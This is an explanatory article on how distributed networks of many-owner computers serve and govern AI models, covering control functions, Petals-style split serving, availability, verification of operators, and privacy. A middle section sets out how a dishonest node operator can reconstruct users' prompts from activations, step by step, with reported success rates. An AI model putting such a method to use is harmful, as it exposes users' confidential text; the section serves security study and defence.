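# Governance of distributed compute networks that host AI systems

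## What these networks are and who controls which part

A distributed compute network for AI is a group of computers that belong to many people and organisations and together run or train AI models. Most chatbot users instead rely on a single company that chooses the model, runs it in data centres it owns or rents, and can quickly change it or switch it off. In a distributed network, different people can hold these powers, so governing it means deciding who holds each power and under what rules.

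A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output fits the examples or rewards it receives. Whoever holds all the weights can run the model and alter it. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, needs far less hardware than training. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between AI and blockchain technology, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) estimate that training a large model can take tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI arithmetic) working in parallel. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 GPUs can serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. This difference is one reason inference suits scattered machines better than training does.

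Each machine in a network is a node, and a person or organisation that runs one or more nodes is a node operator, which some networks call a "host" or "miner". A node may hold the whole model or only part of it. In Petals, a research system, each node holds part of the model, and a request passes through machines belonging to several owners.

### Places and owners

The number of places where the machines are located and the number of parties that contribute them both matter, and people often confuse the two. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) consider the two counts together and give an example of each combination for which they could find one.

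| | Machines in one place | Machines in many places |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | no example, a hypothetical case | INTELLECT-1 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres under its own direction. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet on GPUs from many contributors. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training across distant sites under a central entity, and "decentralised" for training on machines that a community provides, without a central coordinating entity. They wrote about training, but the same distinction applies to inference. The discussion below covers networks with many owners, whether they train models or only serve them.

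They define a network as "decentralised" if it has many owners and no coordinator. In practice, networks often meet the first condition but not the second. They observe that most GPU networks keep at least one kind of centralisation. It can be algorithmic, where a single server synchronises the copies of the model, or operational, where an organisation tells each GPU what to do and monitors its status. In 2025 they knew of no fully decentralised training protocol, although some projects stated that as their goal.

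Writers outside the research literature use "distributed" and "decentralized" even more loosely. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained in the FEE essay *What Does Decentralization Really Mean* that he had found nearly the same diagram in two places online with the two labels swapped. He distinguished the number of computers in a system from the number of people or organisations that ultimately control them. He also pointed out that neither number shows whether the computers all run the same program. If they do, a single bug or a corrupt team of developers can bring them all down.

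### Five functions

A company that serves its own model on its own machines performs five functions at once:

- It owns the hardware, and so can unplug it.
- It holds the weights, and so can copy, alter or delete them.
- It routes requests, choosing which machine answers which user.
- It judges work: whether a machine did the job properly and, where someone else owns the machine, what that owner earns.
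- It changes the rules, meaning the software that nodes run, the conditions for joining, the pay formula and the way of taking decisions.

Different people can control a network's routing, judging and rules. Control over the rules matters most, because whoever can change them can also reassign the routing and the judging. But a rule change cannot erase an operator's own copy of the model weights. In some networks, whoever holds a cryptographic key called an administrator key can change the software or rules directly. In others, changes go to a vote, usually with a quorum, the share of all voting power that must take part for the vote to count. Operators who reject a change can keep running the old version, and if enough of them do, the network splits, which is called a fork.

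In Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, volunteers supply the hardware and the project sets the rules. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months after it turned to the new coronavirus in 2020. The paper conservatively estimates its peak at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, using some 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. That was five times the peak of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer.

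The million people who owned the computers in Folding@home did not decide what research their machines did. *A Trust-Based Approach for Volunteer-Based Distributed Computing* (2021) describes how the volunteer's program asks a central assignment server for work and receives the address of a second server, which supplies the task, collects the result and determines the next task. The current Folding@home user guide still describes a central assignment server. In *Job assignment*, an old thread on the project's forum, one user explained to a newcomer that volunteers could not request a specific project. The Pande Group, the researchers then in charge, set the priorities, and their servers could override volunteers' preferences. By 2020 a consortium of eight laboratories directed the research. Volunteers could still switch off their machines whenever they liked, which Zimmerman and colleagues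 list among the reasons the project's total capacity was hard to estimate.

Volunteer computing of this kind is the forerunner of today's AI networks, which needed different methods because of its limits. Folding@home's tasks run independently of one another, and a machine contacts the servers at the start and end of each task, tens of minutes to a few days apart. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) points out that volunteer computing works best for jobs like these, which break into many independent chunks. A language model is harder to split because each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home as a precedent, but for the same reason they warn against treating its raw operation count as a measure of AI capacity.

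The newer networks, known as "decentralised physical infrastructure networks" or DePINs, pay operators to supply hardware, whereas Folding@home rewards its volunteers with points. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups of participants: the manufacturers of the devices, the developers, the miners who run the devices, and the users who pay for the service. In this scheme, the developers build the core components and issue the currency in which everyone else earns and pays, so they largely set the rules at the start, although the survey describes the networks as community-driven.

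AI networks can also have central control over hardware in many places. *HadAgent* (2026), a paper that proposes a new network and compares existing ones, cites TensorOpera as an example. TensorOpera serves language models on a mix of GPUs in different regions, and one master program sends requests to the worker machines.

### Model direction

Volunteers who run protein simulations have little to disagree with. But an AI model answers people, so operators or users may well care which model the network runs and how it behaves. Model direction is the set of five decisions that determine both.

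Someone has to decide which model the network serves and how to configure it. Configuration covers the standing instructions that precede every conversation, any filters on inputs and outputs, and the numerical precision of the weights, which an operator can lower to save memory with some loss of quality. Someone also has to decide how much capacity each model gets, because most users can't in practice use a model that is on the network's official list but runs on only two slow machines. When the weights change, someone has to pick the training data and someone has to accept the new version. The last decision is whether an update or a withdrawal takes effect, since an update that the developers have announced does nothing until nodes load it, and a withdrawn model keeps answering requests until nodes stop running it.

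These decisions don't have to be put to a vote. Bittensor, for example, pays miners according to scores that validators give them. *HadAgent* describes these scores as weighted by tokens, so validators influence what miners find worthwhile to run even when nobody votes on a model. Other networks may vote often but rarely about models. Allen and colleagues found that in Modulus Labs and Giza, two projects exploring collective governance of inference networks, this governance was limited to the network's technical parameters. A claim that "the community governs" a network is therefore of little use without knowing which of the five decisions the community makes.

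### Ledgers, tokens and stake

Many of these networks keep their accounts on a shared ledger, or blockchain. Allen and colleagues liken it to a public bulletin board where participants can add messages but nobody can remove them. Many computers hold the same record and follow a common procedure to agree on the order of the entries. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, can act on those entries, for instance by releasing a payment once a condition is met.

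The AI model almost never runs on the ledger. On an ordinary blockchain every validating computer repeats every calculation, which would be too expensive for a large model, so the model runs on the network's nodes and the ledger holds payments, votes and scores. A vote can therefore trigger a smart contract automatically, but it cannot by itself change the weights on an operator's machine. Allen and colleagues describe the link between vote and execution as broken for models that run off the ledger, and suggest financial penalties as a partial remedy. Penalties would require proof of what the operator or developer did, and proving how a model was trained is still a research problem.

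Tokens are units of value recorded on the ledger. Networks use them to pay operators and often to distribute votes. Stake is the tokens that a participant locks up in the network. It may give the participant influence, serve as a deposit that the network can partly confiscate after misconduct ("slashing"), or both. A validator is a participant that checks or scores the work of other nodes.

Networks use stake and similar mechanisms largely because accounts are free to open. Suppose eleven operators each own one identical machine, and the network gives every account one vote. If one operator opens eleven accounts and the others open one each, that operator controls a majority, 11 of 21 votes. This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant gains influence by posing as many. If votes are instead proportional to proven computing capacity, as in the network Gonka, the same operator has one eleventh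 of the votes regardless of how many accounts it opens, and would need eleven machines to outvote the other ten operators. Making votes proportional to stake has the same effect, except that the operator would need more tokens rather than more machines.

Both measures tie influence to something that costs money. They stop an attacker from gaining influence by creating fake voters, but a rich participant can still openly buy a majority. Allen and colleagues report wide agreement that token-weighted voting is plutocratic for this reason. Neither measure shows how many independent people control the accounts.

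### The case for building them

Supporters give four main reasons for spreading AI over many owners, and each is a claim that someone can test.

Distributed compute networks advertise low prices. In late 2025 Theta Network offered GPUs at savings of 50 to 70 per cent, and Akash Network reported average savings of 70 to 85 per cent against Amazon's cloud. Allen and colleagues, who collected both figures, say the price of a GPU-hour can be misleading because slow connections between machines can make a job take longer. They prefer to compare the cost of a completed job. On that measure, they expect small jobs, including inference, to be cheaper on these networks, but they found no systematic benchmark that would settle the question. Industry partners helped to fund their survey, and one of its editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company, so their doubts are unlikely to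 come from hostility to the field.

The argument about access is more political. *Fortytwo* (2025), in which one such network presents its own design, objects to AI infrastructure "dominated by a handful of major technology companies". Kryś and colleagues consider counterbalancing those companies the movement's overarching aim. They also expect the largest firms to stay ahead, since those firms can adopt any useful method the decentralised projects invent and run it on far more hardware. If they are right, the projects could still widen access to good models but probably would not match the best ones.

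The privacy case for distributed networks depends on whether they are used for training or inference. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review written partly by employees of FLock.io, a company in the field, lists data privacy risks among the faults of centralised AI, along with single points of failure, bias and limits to growth. The privacy argument has some merit for training, since a hospital, for example, could contribute to a model without sending its records to anyone. Inference is harder to keep private because the user's question travels to a stranger's computer. The usual answer is a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that shields data from the machine's owner and attests which code is running. Allen and colleagues caution that its recent server versions gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, and a node operator has physical access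 to the machine.

The remaining claim is that no single party can censor, capture or shut down the network. Whether this is true depends on who performs the five functions, and Allen and colleagues note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Where it is true, the lack of central control that supporters value worries regulators. Kryś and colleagues worry about models that run with no obvious party to hold accountable and no obvious way to intervene. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to regulate AI when it is used, finds that licences and other national controls become less effective when nodes in several countries each run only part of the inference. The study considers a model on a home computer even harder to oversee, because a network at least has an identity that an authority can monitor.

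## How a model runs on machines with different owners

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word and are unrelated to the tokens on a ledger. For each token, the software looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, in a table. Each of the model's layers transforms these lists in turn and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The software uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. It goes through all the layers again for each new token, so a 300-token answer takes 300 passes.

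Reading the prompt is quicker than generating text, because a single pass can cover all the prompt's tokens. During that pass, each layer produces numbers that it will need again for every later token, and the machine stores them in an attention cache. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* that, for a model the size of GPT-3, the cache for one text of 2,048 tokens takes up 9.6 GB. Only the machines working on a request hold its cache, so when one of them drops out, its part of the cache is lost.

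### Replica serving

In replica serving, each operator holds a whole copy of the model, on one machine or on its own cluster. For each request, a router picks a node from a list of those that offer the model, for instance by distance, queue length or price. The list may come from one company's server or from a directory that the nodes maintain among themselves. The router can be a central program, as in TensorOpera, or run on the user's own computer.

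Whoever controls the router has power over the operators, because an operator earns nothing from a node that gets no requests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Architecture for Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Large Language Model Inference* that the party choosing the route can censor participants. Their document is a draft for discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

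The chosen node does all the remaining work. It reads the prompt, builds the attention cache in its own memory, generates the tokens and streams them back. All 300 passes happen on one operator's hardware, so network delay postpones the start of the answer but doesn't add a wait before each token.

If a node goes offline partway through an answer, the user's program still has the prompt and the part of the answer that has arrived. It can send both to any other node with the same model, which processes them in one pass and continues from there. The rest of the answer may differ from what the first node would have generated, since the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

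The main drawback of a replica network is the hardware each operator needs. Few private individuals own the sixteen H100 GPUs that can serve DeepSeek-R1, so a network for a model of that size depends on relatively few, well-funded operators. Each operator fully controls its copy and can change the standing instructions, lower the precision or load a cheaper model without anyone else's consent. The user sees only the text that comes back.

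### Split serving

In split serving, machines owned by different operators each hold only some of a model's layers. The classic example is Petals, which Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) presented in *PETALS* as a way for people to pool ordinary graphics cards and run BLOOM, a publicly downloadable model with 176 billion weights. The team came from the Russian technology company Yandex, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and several universities.

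At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM takes up 352 GB, which would fill 44 machines with 8 GB of graphics memory each. Petals stores each weight in 8 bits, so it needs only 22. Average accuracy on three language benchmarks was almost the same, at 70.3 per cent with 8 bits and 70.1 per cent with 16. Precision is one of the configuration choices that belong to model direction, and here it also determined how many machines a request depended on.

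In Petals, the user's program is the client, and the machines that hold the model's layers are the servers. The client keeps the embedding table, which for BLOOM has 3.6 billion weights and fits in the memory of a good laptop. Each server holds a run of consecutive layers, called a block below. (The Petals papers use "block" to mean a single layer.)

#### Assigning blocks

Each server selects which layers of the model to host, without a central scheduler. Servers list their layers and measured speed in a directory stored across the participating machines. For each layer, a new server adds up the speeds of the servers that already hold it, then loads the run of consecutive layers where these totals are lowest. If only one slow machine holds layers 33 to 48, the next server with room for sixteen layers will load those.

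Servers also check periodically whether hosting different layers would be better. A server simulates how the others would respond if it switched, and switches only if the network's total speed would rise by at least 20 per cent, because each switch erases the attention caches for the layers the server gives up.

Borzunov and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 206 simulated servers that switched on and off in a daily rhythm, with about 100 to 110 online at the peak and 15 to 25 at the low. The full procedure usually kept the network within 10 to 15 per cent of its best achievable speed. When servers chose layers at random and never moved, the network was down most of the time because some layer had no host. The procedure works without a coordinator, but it relies on owners running the same program and reporting their servers' speed honestly.

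#### Following a request

Before a request starts, the client looks for the fastest chain of servers that covers all the model's layers. It reads the servers' announced speeds, measures the network delay to each candidate and runs a shortest-path search like those in navigation software. It keeps searching in the background so that it can switch to another chain when a server leaves. The user's own computer therefore handles routing, one of the five functions that a company normally performs for its users.

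The client then looks up the embeddings of the prompt and sends them to the first server. That server runs its layers, stores its part of the attention cache and passes the activations to the next server. After the last server finishes, the client computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one and sends its embedding down the same chain. Very little data travels at this stage. In a model of GPT-3's width, the activations for one token come to 24 KiB, and Petals compresses activations to half their size before sending them.

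In Petals, server operators decide which layers to host, and users control much of the configuration. The user's computer picks each token, so the user decides how random the output is and when it stops. Users can also adapt the model by training small additions, which they keep on their own machines while the servers' weights stay fixed. Several users can run differently adapted versions through the same servers at once.

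#### Recovering from a lost server

When a server disappears, its part of the attention cache is lost. The client could restart the answer, but with dozens of unreliable machines a long answer might never finish. The client could instead have every server reprocess the whole text for each token, which removes the need for a cache but requires far more computation.

In Petals, the client instead keeps a second record, which contains every input to each server. When a server fails, the client finds one or more servers that together hold the same layers and sends them the stored inputs. The replacements rebuild the missing part of the cache in one go, while the other servers keep their parts. In the faster version, each server sends its output to the next server and the client at the same time, and those two can compare checksums to confirm that they received the same numbers.

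Borzunov and colleagues compared these methods in 2023 on a smaller BLOOM model, divided into four blocks on four GPUs in one computer, with artificial failures. For texts of 1,024 tokens without any failures, ordinary caching generated 15.5 tokens per second, and the Petals method was about a third slower at 10.7. When one transfer in a thousand failed, ordinary caching with restarts fell to 0.48 tokens per second and Petals to 7.76. At one failure in a hundred, the restarting method did not finish within an hour, while Petals generated 2.17 tokens per second.

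### How fast a split model can answer

Network delay limits the speed of split serving, even with faster chips. If a model's 80 layers are split evenly across five machines, the activations for each token travel from the user to the first machine, through the other four, and back to the user, which makes six network hops. At 50 milliseconds a hop, each token takes 300 milliseconds before any computation. The user therefore gets at most 3.3 tokens per second, and a 300-token answer spends 90 seconds in transit. A replica node, which holds the whole model, adds about 100 milliseconds to the whole answer at the same distance.

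In general, k machines need k + 1 hops for each token. If every server returned its output to the client instead of passing it on, five machines would need ten hops and half a second. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are particularly poorly suited to this arrangement, since 5,000 tokens at 300 milliseconds each take 25 minutes.

Borzunov and colleagues published the following speeds for Petals in 2022 and 2023, all for one user and texts of 128 tokens. "Offloading" is the alternative for someone with a single GPU, who keeps the weights in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU a few layers at a time.

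| Model | Machines | Network round trip | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3 servers, one T4 GPU each | under 5 ms | 2.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 servers, one T4 GPU each | 100 ms | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | offloading | none | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-176B | one server with 3 A100 GPUs | none | 2.46 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 servers, one A100 GPU each | under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| BLOOM-176B | 3 servers, one A100 GPU each | 100 ms | 1.23 |
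| BLOOM-176B | 14 servers in Europe and North America | real internet | 0.83 |
| BLOOM-176B | offloading | none | 0.05 |

The Llama results fit the simple calculation closely. Three machines need four hops, and a round trip of 100 milliseconds means 50 milliseconds per hop, so the delay should add about 200 milliseconds to each token. The time per token rose by 200 milliseconds, from 0.44 to 0.64 seconds. Bandwidth mattered much less. Cutting it to a tenth did not change the Llama speed for short texts.

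The test with fourteen servers is the most realistic because it used personal and university machines with mixed hardware, some of them behind firewalls. The servers generated 0.83 tokens per second, which is less than one word per second. That is still more than four times the 0.18 tokens per second that Borzunov and colleagues calculate as the theoretical maximum for offloading BLOOM, and about seventeen times the offloading speed they measured.

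Network delay slows each user more than it reduces total throughput, because a server can work for one person while another person's activations are in transit. With ten servers on a fast local network, a single user got 1.65 tokens per second, while ten simultaneous users got 1.17 each, or nearly 12 in total. The advantage over offloading mostly disappears for bulk text processing. On Llama 2, the three servers processed 155 tokens per second in large batches, compared with 140 for offloading.

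### How often all the layers are online

A split model can answer only if every block has at least one machine online. Suppose each machine is online for a share p of the time, independently of the others. If r machines hold a copy of a block, the chance that all of them are offline is (1 − p)^r, so the block is available with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. With k blocks, the chance that a complete chain exists is

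(1 − (1 − p)^r)^k

The table gives results for machines that are online 90 per cent of the time. One block means a single machine holds the whole model, as in replica serving. Twenty-two is the number of blocks Petals needed for BLOOM on small GPUs.

| Copies of each block | 1 block | 5 blocks | 22 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 59% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

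All the entries in a row use the same total memory, because r copies of every block add up to r copies of the model. Splitting the model therefore lowers availability for a given amount of hardware, but lets smaller machines take part. A few extra copies of each block restore most of the lost availability.

The weak assumption is that machines go offline independently of one another. Home computers in one region go off at the same hours, and one operator may own several machines. Suppose each of five blocks has three copies, but one operator owns all three copies of one block and switches them on and off together. Availability then drops from 99.5 to about 90 per cent, even though the number of machines is the same, and that operator can stop the model for everyone by leaving.

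Petals can do better than the formula because its servers switch layers to fill gaps, although loading new layers takes a few minutes. Payment alone is not enough, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, penalties cannot restore data that nobody else holds. A network therefore has to arrange for spare copies in advance.

### After Petals

In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues wrote that volunteers kept the public Petals network running continuously. It is unclear whether the network still runs in 2026. In *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference*, Hakim and Hasan (2025) report that they could connect to it as a server but could not test their own routing method as a client, because Petals did not allow modified code on the public network. They don't say when they tried, so their account shows little about the network's present state. If they are right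 about the restriction, the developers kept some control over a network of machines they did not own.

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions LocalAI, an open-source project that added support for split serving, and Nesa, a start-up that combines split serving with a blockchain to make censorship harder. It also cites reports that such systems generate about five tokens per second, faster than every result in the speed table above.

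In an IETF draft, Wang and colleagues try to describe such networks in general, so that separate groups could eventually build parts that work together. The draft is a work in progress with no official standing. It defines roles and procedures but no message formats, and it leaves payment, verification and governance for each network to specify. Wang and colleagues also say that Petals and similar research do not establish how well these systems perform on the public internet among hostile participants.

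Their design would change several things about the journey of a request:

- A signed "manifest" lists the exact weights, tokenizer, safety components and settings that make up a model, and names the rule for authorising updates. Each request refers to one manifest by its digital fingerprint, so a user asks for a specific version and not for whatever is "latest".
- A node can sign a commitment before it starts, and it signs a receipt when it finishes. Each receipt refers to the one before it, which makes it possible to trace who handled what. The signatures don't show that anyone computed the result correctly.
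- Each retry after a failure gets a new number, so a late result from a failed attempt cannot slip into the repaired chain. The network may recover the attention cache from a spare copy or a checkpoint, and otherwise a replacement has to work through all the earlier tokens again.

The manifest matters most for who directs the model. In Petals, the model version that runs depends on what the servers have loaded. The draft requires a network to state who has the authority to publish a manifest. It also separates ownership of hardware, custody of the model files, day-to-day operation, verification and governance, and requires a network to disclose which of these remain centralised.

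An earlier version from March 2026, *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference*, built stake, slashing and reputation into the core design. Missing a deadline was one of the offences for which an operator could lose its stake. By August, Wang and colleagues had made payment optional and advised against slashing for missed deadlines in most cases. A timeout shows only that one observer did not receive a result in time, and if operators are slashed for timeouts, an attacker could make honest ones lose money by delaying traffic.

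### What operators can see

An operator in a replica network receives the prompt as ordinary text and produces the answer, so it can read and store both. Users of commercial AI services face the same exposure, since they must send their prompts verbatim to the provider, which may log them (*Ask in the Crowd*, 2026). But that provider is one known company, whereas in a replica network the router picks the operator that receives the prompt. Encrypting the connection does not stop the operator from reading the prompt, because the node has to decrypt the text to work on it. Running the model inside a trusted execution environment would make the prompt harder for the operator to read.

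Anyone who runs a replica can copy the model's weights, so a developer who wants to keep a model secret will avoid such a network. Qu and colleagues consider split serving unsuitable for proprietary models too, because the participants have to hold parts of the model. In practice, a network can therefore offer only models whose owners have published the weights or agreed to share them.

In split serving, the operators after the user receive activations instead of text. The August version of the IETF draft states that splitting a model does not guarantee confidentiality, although the earlier version listed the privacy risk of sending data to central services among the reasons for decentralising.

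The first server in Petals receives embeddings taken from a public table, so it can use the same table to turn them back into the user's text. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that servers holding the first layers might recover users' data, and advised people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust. Later research has shown that operators of servers much further down the chain can also read prompts.

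#### Reconstructing a prompt

The activations for a given token depend only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who has the weights of the earlier layers can use this to guess the prompt one token at a time. To find the first token, the attacker runs every token in the vocabulary through those layers and keeps the one whose activations match those received. The attacker finds each later token the same way, running every candidate after the tokens already found.

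Recovering a 100-token prompt one token at a time takes at most 3.2 million trials with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, whereas testing complete prompts would take 32,000^100. Qu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the prompt perfectly in principle, but they consider it too slow to use without shortcuts.

*Hidden No More* (2025) reports nearly perfect recovery of prompts from the activations of several current models with public weights. Thomas and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that this is possible because, in practice, two different prompts never produced the same activations. Ritual's blog post on the same attack, *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, reports about 100 per cent accuracy and a running time of a few minutes.

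Qu and colleagues built a faster version of the search and tested how an attacker's place in the chain affects it. Their attacker computes the assigned layers correctly, passes the result on and quietly keeps a copy of what came in. It then works on the copy in two steps:

1. It searches for a set of embeddings that would lead to the recorded activations, with a penalty for embeddings that lie far from those of any real token.
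2. For each position it tests about twenty candidate tokens, ten that lie closest to the embedding it found and ten that a small language model considers likely to come next, and keeps the one whose activations fit best.

The experiments used models with 65 to 70 billion weights and 150 prompts from each of three collections: airline reviews, medical records and cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In the standard test, four participants shared Llama-65B, and the attacker came last, after 60 of the model's 80 layers. The attacker recovered 88.4 per cent of the tokens in the airline reviews, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best earlier method. An attacker in second place, after 20 layers, recovered 92.0 per cent. With five participants, an attacker in last place still recovered 87.5 per cent, so placing an operator late in the chain gives little protection.

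The attacker learns somewhat less about names and other identifying details than these percentages indicate. In the standard test, it recovered about 66 per cent of names and key nouns without error. One reconstructed review had a garbled flight number and date at the start but was almost word-perfect afterwards.

When the user had privately adapted the model, so that the attacker knew the original weights but not all of the changes, the attack was still 85.4 per cent accurate on a 65-billion-weight model. The attacks were simulated on models that are now several years old. Qu and colleagues told the developers of Petals and LocalAI about the findings before publication.

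An attacker can also succeed with less information. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) compared three attackers with different amounts of data and different limits on queries to the model. They report that the two less restricted attackers recovered more than 90 per cent of the prompt text, while the most restricted, which had few queries and no training data of its own, typically recovered more than 50 per cent.

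An attacker of this kind leaves no trace because it does its work correctly, so it passes tests of whether a node ran the right model. In split serving, an honest operator sees only numbers and cannot tell what kind of request the machine is helping to answer, but a dishonest one can read most of the request.

#### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to make the activations less precise before sending them. Qu and colleagues added random noise, but the attacker still recovered 87.7 per cent of the tokens with a small amount and 79.5 per cent with ten times as much, by which point the model's answers were much worse. Rounding the activations to 8 bits did little to stop the attack. Rounding to 4 bits made the attack substantially less accurate but also badly damaged the model's text.

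Other schemes scramble the data in a secret way. *DeepInvert* (2026) describes methods that renumber the vocabulary to hide from the server which number stands for which token. An attacker can often undo this by comparing the embeddings with a public table. PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, three schemes for private inference, shuffle the activations instead. Shuffling moves the numbers around without changing them, so an attacker can still check whether a guess fits. The attack described on Ritual's blog breaks these three schemes.

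Scrambling the attention cache has also failed. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) presents an attack on KV-Cloak, which disguises the cache with secret transformations. The attacker learns the disguise from one specially constructed text of 2,048 tokens. The attack identified every token in 602 prompts, including in a test with caches from a running server. Changing the secrets cut the success rate to 0.4 per cent, but it returned to 100 per cent once the attacker learned the new disguise in the same way. The attack reveals a prompt's tokens but not their order, though a language model can restore much of the meaning by rearranging them.

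In *Cascade*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) propose a different approach, in which several parties run the model together but each handles only some of the positions in the text. They report that it resists machine-learning attacks and a generalised form of the attack in *Hidden No More*, and that it is orders of magnitude faster than cryptographic methods. To gain this speed, it gives up mathematical guarantees of secrecy, and its designers ran the security tests themselves. The scheme seems harder to use in an open network, where one operator can pose as several and might collect all the pieces.

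Another option is to train the system to send activations that reveal less about the prompt. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) does this by reducing the statistical link between activations and prompt while trying to preserve answer quality. It reports reductions in attack success of up to 35 per cent. This helps, but some attacks would still succeed, so a user with a confidential document needs stronger protection.

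Cryptography can provide stronger protection. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot decrypt, but Qu and colleagues consider it too slow for a large language model. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result without seeing one another's inputs, but Thomas and colleagues say it does not scale to large models.

For now, the most dependable protection is to choose who takes part. Borzunov and colleagues suggested in 2023 that laboratories or small companies with a shared confidential dataset could set up a closed Petals network. This works but gives up open membership. Wang and colleagues suggest giving each machine more consecutive layers, so that fewer parties see the activations. This also reduces network hops, but it excludes the small machines that split serving makes useful.

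## Checking that a node ran the model it was paid to run

An operator paid a fixed fee per request earns more when each answer costs less to produce. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists common ways to cut that cost. An operator can load a smaller model, lower its precision, skip layers, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, cut short the model's hidden reasoning, or resend an old answer to a similar question. If the operator does this for only a small share of requests, users cannot tell from the text. Song writes about companies that keep their models secret, but a node operator can save money in the same ways.

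An operator may also want to change the model's answers. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) mentions retraining a model to introduce biases and adding a hidden instruction to every prompt. Such changes need not save any money, because a single altered answer may be worth far more to the operator than the fee, for example if a trading program acts on it.

Networks can check operators by repeating some of their work, comparing fingerprints of the model's activations, requiring a cryptographic proof, or relying on special hardware.

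### Why honest machines give different answers

Two machines running the same model can return different texts for the same request, so the simplest check, repeating the request on a second machine and comparing the texts, fails. The texts can differ because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for each value it computes, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing at once.

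*MarginGate* (2026) reports that varying only the number of simultaneous requests changed between 0.32 and 0.59 per cent of tokens, depending on the model and the kind of problem. If each token has an independent 0.4 per cent chance of changing, a 300-token answer has a 70 per cent chance of at least one change. After the first change, the rest of the answer can be completely different, because each new token depends on the ones before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

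Special software can fix the order of the additions, which makes results identical on identical hardware. But a network with many owners usually has many kinds of GPU, so its validators have to tolerate small differences in results. A dishonest operator can therefore reduce computation in any way that keeps the differences within that tolerance.

### Repeating a random sample of requests

A validator that holds the model's weights can check an answer without generating it again. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which produces the model's scores for every possible next token at each position. Karvonen and colleagues put this pass at three to five times the speed of generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on contributors' GPUs, reports up to 100 times for its own checks.

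Karvonen and colleagues built a test called Token-DiFR on this idea:

1. The node and the validator use the same random seed. To pick a token, common serving software adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. With the same seed, both machines draw the same random numbers.
2. The validator runs its single pass and works out which token it would have picked at each position.
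3. Where the node picked a different token, the validator records how far that token's total fell below the best one. A near tie suggests rounding, and a wide gap suggests a different model or setting.
4. The validator averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

On most honest setups, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The table shows how well the test separated dishonest from honest batches for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is.

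| Change made by the node | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attention cache stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

A single answer of ordinary length can reveal heavy compression, but milder changes show up only over many answers. If a network checks 1 per cent of requests and answers average 300 tokens, a node serves about 1,000 requests before validators have 3,000 tokens to judge, so the network has to keep a running score for each node. When the validator used the same type of GPU and the same software as the node, the test detected even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

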